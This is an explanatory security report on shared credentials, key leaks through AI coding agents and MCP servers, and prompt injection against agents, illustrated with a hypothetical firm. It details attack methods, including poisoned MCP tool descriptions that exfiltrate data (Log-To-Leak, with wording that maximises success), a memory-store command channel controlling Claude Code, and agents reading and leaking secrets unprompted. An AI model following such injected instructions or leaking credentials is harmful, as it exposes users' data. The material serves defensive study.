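At 02:10 on a Tuesday, somebody uses the invented firm's database key to export 40,000 customer records. The job takes three minutes, and whoever ran it deletes it straight afterwards. On Friday a colleague notices the unusual volume and starts to investigate.

The database log records the time, the key, the number of records and a network address. The address is the office network's, and all 17 callers share it because the five scripts run on a server there and staff who work from home connect through it. The program was identified in the request as a common Python library, which all five scripts and the ticket agent use and an intruder could easily use too. Names of ordinary Python libraries are among the traces that Larsen and colleagues published from the Drift thefts. The key's permissions covered exports, so the database allowed the export.

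Next the investigator checks the model provider's usage report, which shows 60 requests under the shared model key between 02:05 and 02:15. If there had been none, she could have ruled out the firm's agents, provided they all use that key. But two of the scripts call the model every night, and 60 requests is normal. The administrative log shows that nobody created or changed a key that week. The provider has no text for her to read because nobody enabled content logging.

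The only remaining place to look is the machines themselves. Nine of the twelve laptops have traces from the ticket agent, and none of those traces contains an export. The employees using the other three laptops had cleared their history, which they were allowed to do. The scripts log only errors.

At this point she can't tell which of four explanations is right, because all four produce the same line in the database log. An employee may have run the export by hand, or a script may have malfunctioned. A customer's ticket may have contained instructions that led one of the agents to request it, or an outsider may have got onto the office network with a copied key. The firm will probably have to treat the event as a theft, and the three people who cleared their history can't show that they had nothing to do with it. Individual records help identify the culprit and also protect everyone else.

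With 17 separate keys, the first log entry would have identified a specific key, such as the billing script's, and the investigator would have had one server to examine and one key to cancel. She still wouldn't know whether the script had run the export or somebody had copied its key, or, if the script calls a model, what text the model had read. Separate keys identify the program fairly well and help identify the person if each person has one, but they don't help identify what the model read.

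### Why the key stays switched on

The safe response on Friday is to revoke the database key at once. That would stop whoever made the export, if they are an outsider, but it would also stop the ticket agent, the billing script and everything else that uses the key. The investigator doesn't have a list of those programs. She could revoke the key and wait for complaints, but if an unattended script failed, people might not notice until customers didn't receive their invoices.

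The gentler method is to issue a second key, move the callers to it one at a time, and revoke the old key when the last has moved. This keeps the service running, but the thief also keeps access until all 17 callers have moved. If 16 move by Monday and the person who wrote the last script is on holiday for two weeks, the firm must either break that script or leave the stolen key active.

An employee's routine departure can force the same choice, because a static token often stops working when its creator's account closes, as Winterford and colleagues note. If the employee who set up the ticket agent leaves, closing that account may stop all 17 callers at once. A manager who has seen this happen has a reason to leave the next departed employee's account open.

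Delay is not inevitable, since a firm that knows its callers and has practised replacing the key could finish within an hour. Revocation can also be disruptive with separate tokens. SecurityWeek reports that the connection between Salesloft and Salesforce was restored only on 7 September, 18 days after the tokens were revoked. As a precaution, Cloudflare disconnected every third-party integration from its Salesforce system, not just Drift, and then reconnected them one by one with new secrets. Cloudflare could have disconnected Drift alone, an option that a firm with a single shared key does not have.

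### Service accounts and gateways

An experienced administrator might object that software normally puts many callers behind one credential. An online shop may have a million customers, while its program logs in to the database through a single service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Nobody expects the shop to open a database account for each customer.

The objection is correct. The shop's program checks who each customer is before it sends a query, and it can record that identity next to the query, so the shop can trace queries to customers even though the database's log doesn't identify them. The firm lacks such a record because its 17 callers each send the key directly to the database, with no program in between to check or record who they are.

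A gateway can supply the missing record of who made each request, even if the database still has only one key. Each of the 17 callers gets its own credential for the gateway, and only the gateway has the database key. When a request arrives, the gateway identifies the caller, applies its rules, writes a log entry and forwards the request. If it also passes on an identifier that the database records, an investigator can match the two logs line by line. Cancelling one caller's gateway credential doesn't interrupt access for the other 16.

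This only works if no copies of the database key remain elsewhere. If the firm leaves the old key in a script, an export made with it bypasses the gateway's log. The firm should replace the database key on the day the gateway takes over. It also needs a log of individual calls. Merge's *Get organization usage*, from the documentation of a commercial gateway, describes a billing report that totals spending by project, key and supplier, with a day as the finest interval. A three-minute export could not be picked out of those daily totals.

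The gateway also identifies only the callers that connect to it directly. If twelve employees use one ticket agent and the agent has a single gateway credential, the log will identify the agent but, again, not the employee. To record the employee, the agent has to pass on a verified identity for the person who started the task, which per-user tokens can do. The gateway now holds the keys to everything behind it, so the firm has built a small version of Drift's token store. This seems a reasonable trade only if somebody maintains the gateway properly, because a neglected one concentrates the risk without producing usable records.

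### The privacy cost of full traces

Only a record of the text can show what input preceded an action, and that text is often sensitive. A full trace of the ticket agent would contain customers' complaints, addresses and order histories, along with whatever employees typed into the agent. Customers also paste in things they shouldn't. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for credentials, yet its support cases contained 104 tokens. Copying such tickets into a trace archive creates a second place from which they can be stolen.

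Employees also have an interest in who can read transcripts collected for security investigations, because these show how quickly somebody works, what they had to ask for help with and perhaps what they think of their manager. Anthropic's *Compliance API* lists transcripts from coding, office and browser sessions among the content that an Enterprise customer's security, legal and compliance teams can retrieve. An employer can investigate what caused one export without letting everyone read all the transcripts.

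For most purposes, a firm can keep a thinner record. For each tool call, it could store the person, program, key, tool, arguments and time, plus a hash of each ticket or document the model had read. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and the same text always produces the same string. The firm doesn't need to keep a second copy of a ticket that still exists, because an investigator can use the hash to confirm that the model read exactly that version, but nobody can recover a deleted ticket from its hash.

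The full text could then be kept for less time and read by fewer people, though it is hard to say how long to keep it. Cloudflare heard about its export six days after it happened, so a 30-day archive would have been enough. But Salesloft's intruder entered its GitHub account in March and the thefts became known in August, when a 30-day archive would have held nothing from the original break-in.

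## How keys leak from AI integrations

The leak calculation for the hypothetical firm used a 2% chance that each copy of its database key would leak in a year, but did not explain how copies leak. In many documented cases, a person or program put the key somewhere to make a tool work, and more people or programs could read it there than anyone had considered.

### One pasted key, five stages

Suppose the ticket agent's lookups begin to fail, and an employee pastes the failing request, including the database key, into a coding assistant's chat to ask what is wrong. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide what can happen next into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for keeping keys out of agents' reach. Their scheme puts known problems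 in order but doesn't measure how often a key passes from one stage to the next.

A reusable secret can enter an AI integration through a user's message, a prompt template, source code, a tool definition or an MCP server's configuration. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes pasting a failing API call, "key and all", as one of the two worst ways for a secret to reach a model.

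In the propagation stage, ordinary software copies the key. The assistant resends the conversation, including the key, with each request. Kenney and colleagues list conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages as other places the key can end up. If the assistant returns a corrected script containing the key and the employee saves that script to the firm's code repository, the repository has a copy too. If the assistant keeps notes for later sessions, a note on how to reach the customer database may also contain the key.

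Even when a model recognises that a key has been exposed, it can't undo the exposure. In *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, nxb1t gave keys to two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. The model in Codex suggested at the end of the conversation that the user replace the keys. The model in OpenCode refused to work with them and advised treating them as compromised. Both programs had saved the keys in their local session history anyway.

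Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through the software supply chain in late 2025, stole credentials from the machines it infected. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), published by GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, uses data from 6,943 of those machines to show how widely secrets are copied. The machines held 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, an average of about nine each. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, which many developers share.

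The trigger is whatever causes someone or something to disclose or misuse one of the copies. It can be prompt injection, but Kenney and colleagues also include ordinary model error, which needs no attacker. Execution is using the key to read, change, delete or publish data, consume computing power or reach further systems. The damage depends on the key's permissions.

Persistence means that the key, a bearer credential, still works after the employee deletes the chat. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them on public GitHub. In January 2026, 64% of those found in 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. These are different groups of secrets, so the comparison is rough, but the small drop from 77% to 64% suggests that a key that survives its first year in public will probably survive several more. GitGuardian says owners leave keys active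 because they fear outages, which is also why the hypothetical firm hesitated to revoke its database key.

The right remedy depends on the stage. Kenney and colleagues argue that a good design can eliminate introduction and propagation, because a key that never enters the model's input leaves no copies there. Execution needs other controls, since the model can misuse a tool without seeing the tool's key.

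### Approved commands that contain passwords

A key can also get into a file without anyone pasting it there. Coding agents normally ask before they run a command, and developers get tired of answering. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asks Claude Code to look at a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the password, and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the entire command, including the password, as an approval rule in a settings file in the project folder. If the developer later publishes the folder, they also publish the password.

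The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for such files and published its results in November 2026. It found 104,185 copies of the settings file, 1,122 of which held a total of 1,379 real secrets, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 in the repositories' history, in a settings file that teams share, and in agent chat transcripts that people had stored with their code. The total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked.

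About 1% of the files held a secret, but the risk grows with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent Claude models, which is unsurprising because the fault is in how Claude Code saves approvals. A more careful model might put fewer passwords in commands, but Claude Code would still save any that appeared there. Of 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code stored the full command by default. IT Post reports that the head of Claude Code said on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic was considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals.

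The same file appears in published software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports an earlier scan of roughly 46,500 packages, of which 428 included the settings file. Thirty-three of those files, or one in 13, contained live credentials, a much higher rate than Apiiro's, though the two scans covered different material and may have defined a credential differently. Secret scanners often miss these leaks because they look for known patterns in source code, but these keys are inside commands in an AI tool's settings.

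Expertise also offers little protection. A security professional writing at ironPeak approved commands after glancing at each for half a second, and later found database passwords and API keys in the history of their own repository.

Keys also leak through instruction files, which are text files that a coding agent reads at the start of a session to learn how to work on a project. A manual for humans can show a placeholder where the key belongs, but an agent can't connect with a placeholder, so developers put in the real key. Radware's *The New .env* found that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. A team that checked only its manuals would have missed it.

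### Agents that read whole configuration files

An agent can also find a key that nobody gave it. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how this usually happens. A developer asks an agent to connect a program to an API, and the agent opens the project's secrets file to look up the key's name. The file lists names and values together, so the live key also enters the model's input.

Roleke, an independent developer, tested this by planting realistic but fake secrets in six software projects. One request was to look around the code and help with setup. Every agent exposed at least one secret in each project on every run. In one project, Canvas, the agents exposed only one on average, perhaps because its secrets were spread over several files. The test was small, and the request made the agents likely to open configuration files, but developers often make that request.

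*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported that a coding assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, exposing production passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system. The trouble began during a routine code review, when an assistant couldn't find its configuration file and collected all of the computer's variables instead. The confession is weak evidence by itself, because a model can produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate, and the session logs would be better evidence. Still, the behaviour matches what Roleke provoked on purpose, and it happened without any action by an outsider.

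The harm depends on where the text goes next. If the key reaches only the model provider and the session history on one laptop, the owner can replace it and may never see any misuse. The harm is greater if the agent repeats the key in a code review that the whole company can read. Sometimes the tool itself sends far more than the task needs. Sonar reports that a security researcher recorded the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, and saw it upload developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. The traffic included an unredacted test API key and test database password, both planted as bait in a secrets file.

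### How MCP servers handle credentials

Many of these keys start out in MCP configuration. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for Astrix, a company that sells security for non-human identities, examined more than 5,200 open-source projects. About 88% of the servers required credentials. Some 53% relied on static credentials (API keys or personal access tokens), and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers with API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

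Astrix downloaded each project's README, the introductory page with installation instructions, and had a language model classify the text. This was less thorough than analysing the code, which Astrix did not do. About 30% of the projects did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages presumably describe some 3,600 servers. The model also classed 26.4% of servers as "Unknown" because their READMEs mentioned credentials of no clear type.

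The main conclusion holds even if every unknown server used OAuth, because OAuth's share would then rise to about 35%, well below 53%. Misclassified servers or changes since October 2025 could narrow the gap. A README also shows only what a server's author recommends, and a company may have set up the same server more safely.

The 79% figure is easy to misread too. Under the MCP specification, local servers should read keys from environment variables, and the weak point is usually the file that supplies the value. Astrix released a free tool that fetches the key from a vault when the server starts and passes it on through an environment variable, so a server using it would still count towards the 79%.

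GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, were valid when tested. It attributes the leaks partly to popular setup guides, which often have users write the key directly into the configuration file. Among the valid secrets, 34% were keys for three web-search and web-scraping services (Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave), which would mostly give a thief free searches. Another 19.2% were Google API keys, and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. The connection strings are more alarming than the search keys because they typically contain a password and may give access to a company's data.

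GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services across all public GitHub code in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets of every kind rose 34% to 28.65 million, but commits (saved changes to code) rose 43%, so overall leaks per commit fell by about 6%. Leaks of AI service keys grew faster than commits, though probably not faster than the use of AI services, which the count doesn't adjust for.

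GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It warns against treating this as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and publish. Developers who use coding agents may also be less experienced, as 54% of those active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. If newcomers both leak more secrets and use agents more, part of the gap would be due to who uses the agents.

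### What the leak counts miss

These figures count only what one company's scanner recognised in public places. Kenney and colleagues call GitGuardian's previous annual figure "a vendor measurement, not a census". Such counts depend on which patterns the scanner looks for, what it classifies as a secret and how it handles duplicates. Some of the detected secrets may no longer work, and thieves may never have used the ones that do.

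Most of the places where the hypothetical firm's key might be are not public. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the incidents it recorded began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where colleagues share keys while trying to fix urgent problems. Session histories on laptops and keys that customers store with a hosting company don't appear in a search of public GitHub either. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets store of its app-hosting service and advised users to replace their keys. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every key.

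The 2,117 valid secrets may not include every dangerous one, because scanners cannot check every type of secret. A scanner can check a Google key by sending a request to Google, but it cannot check a password for a database inside a company's network this way. GitGuardian reports that 46% of critical secrets have no validity check. The other 21,891 secrets in the MCP files therefore include some that are invalid and some that nobody could test.

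### Tools that reach beyond their description

An MCP server can expose keys even if its own configuration contains none, because a local server usually runs with all of its user's file permissions. An employee who approves a tool call allows it to run but doesn't limit which files the server can open. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a tool with a harmless description can read files outside its stated purpose, which they call filesystem capability laundering.

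Their definition compares two sets. Reach(t) contains every file access that tool t can make when an outsider influences its arguments, for instance through text the agent has read. B(t; d) contains the accesses that the tool's description and its deployment d justify. The tool has the flaw if

Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)

which means that at least one reachable access falls outside the justified set. For a tool that is supposed to work in one project folder, reading a private login key from elsewhere on the laptop would be enough. So would reading the configuration file that holds the keys for all the other MCP servers.

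Huang and colleagues started with 21,097 servers listed in nine public directories and narrowed them down, as the table shows. The rows count different units, and only the last row contains confirmed flaws.

| Step | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 21,097 server listings | The starting pool |
| Screening by category | 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) | The server handles files although its main category is something else |
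| Automated code scan | 2,818 of 4,292 servers | The code contains a pattern that may be unsafe |
| Three-case test | 150 tool instances | The tool exposed or affected something outside its inferred limits |

The 16.4% figure is only a reason to look more closely. For example, a memory server that saves its notes to disk handles files without being a file tool, and there is nothing wrong with that. Huang and colleagues call the figure a coarse screening signal, and they had no independent labels to measure its accuracy.

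The three-case test used a fake credential planted outside the files a tool should need and an ordinary file among them. It also used a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, configured to the tool's inferred limits.

1. They sent the tool a malicious request without the sandbox. The test counted only if the planted credential came back in the response.
2. They sent an ordinary request with the sandbox on, and the tool had to work normally.
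3. They repeated the malicious request with the sandbox on, and this time the credential had to stay out of the response.

Without the second case, a sandbox that broke the tool would have looked like a success. In 136 of the 150 confirmed instances, the evidence was the exact text of the planted credential. In the other 14, it was something else, such as a file the tool had written. A plain file path was enough to exploit 144 of the instances, and the remaining six needed the path inside a properly formatted document. In 38 instances, the tool checked the path but the request got past the check.

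Two ordinary-looking calls to Anthropic's own Git server could expose a private key to an agent. One tool stages files, marking them for inclusion in the next commit. It should have accepted only files in the chosen repository, but it didn't check. If an agent named a private key stored elsewhere, the tool copied the key's contents into Git's internal storage. A second tool, which displays staged changes, then returned those contents to the agent. Both calls named the correct repository, and neither tool's description mentioned reading private keys.

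The server's tool for creating repositories had a related flaw: it could turn a folder of private keys into a repository, and the other tools could then read the keys without reaching outside a repository. The maintainers have fixed the staging flaw and removed the repository-creation tool. Huang and colleagues ran the full three-case test only on the staging flaw. They identified the repository-creation flaw by reading the code, and the official advisory credits a different researcher with reporting it first.

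Dividing 150 by 21,097 would not give the share of flawed servers, because one server can have several flawed tools and the tests covered only selected candidates that would run on the researchers' machines. Python servers started 86% of the time and Rust servers 12%. The tests also began at the tool call, so they didn't measure how often an outsider could get an agent to make that call. A language model helped draft each tool's limits, and nobody has measured how accurate they are. If a limit was too narrow, legitimate access would look like a flaw. The Git cases are more convincing than the total because a repository has an obvious boundary.

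### What a thief can do with a model key

The obvious use for a stolen model key is to run models at the owner's expense. This looks less serious than opening a database with a stolen database key, but it can be costly on its own. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes a theft in March 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a fault in the control panel silently switched off the panel's login check. An intruder found the panel, asked an agent for its model key and spent three weeks using the credits.

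A working METR key had ended up on a server outside the organisation's control. The key had no spending cap, and the theft didn't stand out because METR's normal evaluations use so much. METR didn't have to pay for the stolen usage because the provider had donated the credits. It has since tightened its rules on keys on outside servers and added spending alerts where it can. METR believes the intruder reached no sensitive information.

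Some model API keys also give access to the files and agents' notes that providers store for their customers. Claude's memory stores, for example, are sets of text files in which agents keep information between sessions. Darktrace's *Living off the AI*, published in November 2026, demonstrates how an intruder could use them as a hidden channel for controlling a coding agent. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) reports Darktrace's finding that someone with an organisation's key can add a store even if the organisation doesn't use the agent service for which Anthropic built the feature.

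In the demonstration, the researchers played an intruder who had already compromised a developer's machine and found Claude credentials on it. They created a store with three files, one each for check-ins, jobs and results. Claude Code, running with its confirmation prompts turned off, read each job, which was written in plain English, carried it out and recorded the result. Over nine jobs, it mapped a simulated company network, found a working account and downloaded a 1 GB file. It then uploaded the file in three pieces to Anthropic's file storage, where the intruder could collect it.

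All the instructions and results passed through the web address that Claude Code contacts anyway. The key gave the intruder a channel that looked normal, but getting into the network required a compromised machine. Darktrace did not exploit a vulnerability in the Claude platform, did not test other platforms, and has not seen the technique in a real attack. Its chief AI officer told Zorz that OpenAI has an equivalent of the file-upload service, and that a standard Claude API key can access memory stores while OAuth credentials can't. For a developer who only needs a coding assistant, that is a good reason to log in with OAuth and keep no API key on the laptop.

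The consequences for the hypothetical firm depend on what else its shared model key gives access to. If the ticket agent keeps notes on customers in a memory store that can be read with that key, a thief could read the notes without access to the customer database. The thief could also change the notes, and the agent would later read the altered version. Other programs' files in the same project may be exposed too, if the provider lets any key in the project retrieve them. A spending cap wouldn't prevent any of this, because reading a few notes costs almost nothing.

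## Prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's access

Someone may be able to get the hypothetical firm's customer records without stealing the database key, by influencing a program that already has it. The ticket agent has the key, and anyone can give it text to read by sending the firm a ticket.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and poisoned descriptions

In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model types the rogue instructions. For example, a visitor to a shop's chatbot might claim to be the manager and demand a discount code. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned tool descriptions as a special case of indirect injection. An MCP server's developer puts the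 instructions in a tool's name, description or argument list, all of which reach the model.

A malicious ticket is indirect injection because a customer writes it but an employee runs the agent. If the firm put the same agent on its website and a customer typed the same words to it, that would be direct injection. The distinction matters because developers publish separate figures for the two, and their models resist direct injection better.

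Unlike a malicious ticket, which affects only the runs in which the agent reads it, a poisoned tool description can reach the model on every task. Its author can also change it after the user has approved the server. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration of this by the security company Invariant Labs. The researchers ran an MCP server with a "random fact of the day" tool next to a legitimate WhatsApp server. The fact tool was harmless at first, but its description later changed, and the new text led the agent to send the user's message history to an attacker's phone number through the real WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool and never had to approve the malicious one.

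### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

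A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The ticket agent can become one because the database checks only the key, not who the lookup is for.

Hardy's compiler received the file name through one known argument, so a programmer could find where the compiler used its own permission on a file the user had chosen. This is harder with an agent, because any sentence it reads can influence how it uses its access.

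### One ticket, two attacks

Suppose an attacker opens an account with the firm, becomes customer 500 and sends a ticket that contains instructions for the agent.

In one version, the attacker tries to steal the key. The ticket leads the agent to open a configuration file on an employee's laptop, find the database key and include it in the reply. This works only if the agent can read that file or the key is already in the model's input. Because the key is a bearer credential, an attacker who obtains it can use it without the agent.

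In the other version, the ticket leads the agent to look up customers 412, 413 and 414 and put their addresses in the reply to customer 500, without exposing the key. These are ordinary tool calls, so the database returns the records.

| | Stolen key | Misused agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can reach | Everything the key permits | Whatever the agent's tools allow |
| How long it lasts | Until the firm replaces the key | As long as the agent keeps reading and following the attacker's text |
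| What the database log shows | The shared key, perhaps from an unfamiliar address | The shared key from the usual address |
| Effect of replacing the key | Ends the attack, but interrupts all 17 callers | None, because the agent gets the new key too |
| Effect of moving the key out of the agent's reach | Prevents the theft | None |

An investigator who treats the second attack like the first would replace the key and move all 17 callers to the new one without fixing the problem.

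### Four premises

The argument that an agent like this is unsafe has four premises:

1. Outsiders can write some of what the agent reads.
2. The model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data.
3. The agent has access that those outsiders lack.
4. The results can get back out to them.

If all four are true, an outsider can sometimes obtain data they have no right to see, without a stolen credential. (A service between the agent and the model provider could also alter the model's response in transit, which requires no injection.)

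The software developer Simon Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta". *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) lists its elements as access to private data, exposure to potentially malicious instructions and a way to send data back to an attacker. These correspond to premises 3, 1 and 4. The trifecta also assumes that the model is unreliable, since a model that never followed instructions in an outsider's text could safely have all three.

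Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) cites Willison's trifecta and restates it "in technical terms" as a model that interprets language, tools that it can call by itself, and access to private data. That version doesn't require the agent to read content from outsiders or be able to send data to them. An agent that reads only the company's own accounts and reports only to the company's own accountant would therefore count as dangerous under Supabase's version but not under Willison's.

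Premise 4 is necessary only for stealing information. If the ticket agent can issue refunds, an attacker who gets it to refund a nonexistent order has succeeded, whatever the reply contains.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Most useful agents read text written by outsiders, often because that is their purpose. A support agent reads tickets, a coding agent reads bug reports and a research agent reads web pages. An agent that summarises only documents written by the firm's own staff is an exception, until somebody gives it a supplier's PDF. MCP servers add more outside text through their tool descriptions.

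Injected text can affect tasks that begin after it arrives. SmarterArticles reports that attackers have begun planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust in later sessions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included an agent's memory and Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome.

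Attempts also appear to be increasing. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point reported in July that its detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection doesn't mean the model obeyed. The increase could also be due to a better detector or new customers testing their own defences, and it covers only three months. But at 1%, an agent that makes 500 model requests a day would receive about five suspicious prompts. An agent that reads public tickets could receive more, and one that reads internal documents presumably fewer.

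### How often models follow injected text

A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equally strict separation. Its input is one sequence of text, in which markers distinguish the operator's instructions from other content, such as a tool's output. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority. This usually works, but it is a learned tendency that clever or unusual wording can defeat.

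Published success rates for prompt injection vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

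These numbers also show why a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.822^20 ≈ 0.98

The attack success rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so the attempts were evidently not independent. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others. Repeating the attack still more than quadrupled the attacker's chance of success.

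Anthropic's next generation of models resisted prompt injection better in coding tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after failures, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, attackers averaged about 0.8 successes per scenario, though a few weak scenarios could account for all of them. The result is far more reassuring if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

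Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which reports these results, describes the underlying model as broadly comparable to its predecessors Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents. Its resistance scores fell between theirs on coding and computer use, but it achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since released newer versions.

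OpenAI's figures show that its models resist direct injection better than indirect injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

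A failure rate of 2.87% is low for one ticket, but an attacker can send many for free. If each ticket had an independent 2.87% chance of working, 24 tickets would give the attacker even odds of at least one success. Those odds would be lower if the chance varied between situations, as it did in the Opus 4.6 results, and could be higher if the attacker learned from the agent's replies.

Outside testers generally report higher rates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May 2026 results for five models on an indirect injection benchmark.

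| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Developer's test, constrained coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Developer's test, graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (weakest of the five) | LivePI | 29.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Developer's test, coding, adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
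| GPT-6 Sol | Developer's test, indirect injection | 2.87% |

The first four rows all concern one model, and its rates range from 0% to 78.6%. Each developer also chose its own tasks and attacks, so the table can't rank the developers. A firm would learn most from a test that resembles how its own agent is used. For the ticket agent, that would mean repeatedly sending it hostile tickets.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in finding them. But the developers' own figures also show that current models resist most injections, and none of these results would justify relying on a model to resist all of them.

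### Log-To-Leak

Hu and colleagues tested an attack in which the injected text comes from a tool supplier. The user has connected the agent to a legitimate MCP server, such as PayPal's, and to one run by an attacker. The attacker can only write the descriptions of its own tools, and can't see the user's request or change the legitimate server. One of those descriptions contains an instruction to call a logging tool after each task. If the agent complies, it sends the attacker the user's request, the legitimate server's name and response, and the agent's own answer.

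The attack is hard to notice because the user still gets the answer they wanted. A tester who checks only whether the agent completed its task would record a success.

The experiment covered 555 requests, five legitimate servers and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Two of the 20 server-model combinations produced no usable result because GPT-5 couldn't form valid tool calls for those servers. In the other 18, the agent made the extra call in 62.64% to 100% of runs. When it did, accuracy across the four pieces of information ranged from 76.55% to 95.64%.

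In 16 combinations, the attack changed the completion rate for legitimate tasks by at most 6.63 percentage points. The exceptions were GPT-5 on GitHub, where the rate fell by 21.5 points, and GPT-5 on the mapping service Mapbox, where it fell by 18.4 points. A user might notice drops that large but would probably attribute them to the model rather than to an attack.

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, was misled least often on GitHub, 62.64% of the time, while GPT-5 complied every time. Perhaps a model that is better at following detailed instructions is also better at following the attacker's, but four models are too few to establish this.

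The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often the attack worked. Hu and colleagues divided the instruction into four parts: when to make the extra call, the name of the logging tool, an official-sounding reason, and a statement that the step was compulsory. The best version with only the tool's name and a direction to use it worked in 12.4% of runs, while the best version with all four parts worked in 66.8%. Specifying when to make the call mattered most. Without it, the best combination of the other three parts worked in only 34.3% of runs.

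Hu and colleagues also tested several defences on GPT-4o with GitHub. The attack still worked in 59.58% of runs when the user's request was repeated around the untrusted text, in 55.38% when a second model inspected the descriptions, and in 60.47% with a defence that plans the permitted sequence of tool calls. One injection detector missed all 100 poisoned descriptions. Another flagged 91 of them, but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones.

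The false alarms are understandable because honest tool descriptions often tell a model when to call the tool and what to do first, so they look like instructions. The poisoned descriptions differed mainly in where the data would go, which a filter can't detect from the description alone. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the call itself and requiring separate authorization to send one server's data to another, but they did not test this.

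The attack also worked in two ordinary products, in one configuration of each (Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5). All the models tested are old by now, and newer ones may resist the attack better. The attack works only if the user enables the attacker's server and the application lets the agent call the logging tool without a separate check. An employee who clicks "always allow" would satisfy the second condition. These were controlled tests with harmless logging tools, so they don't show how often anyone attacks real users this way.

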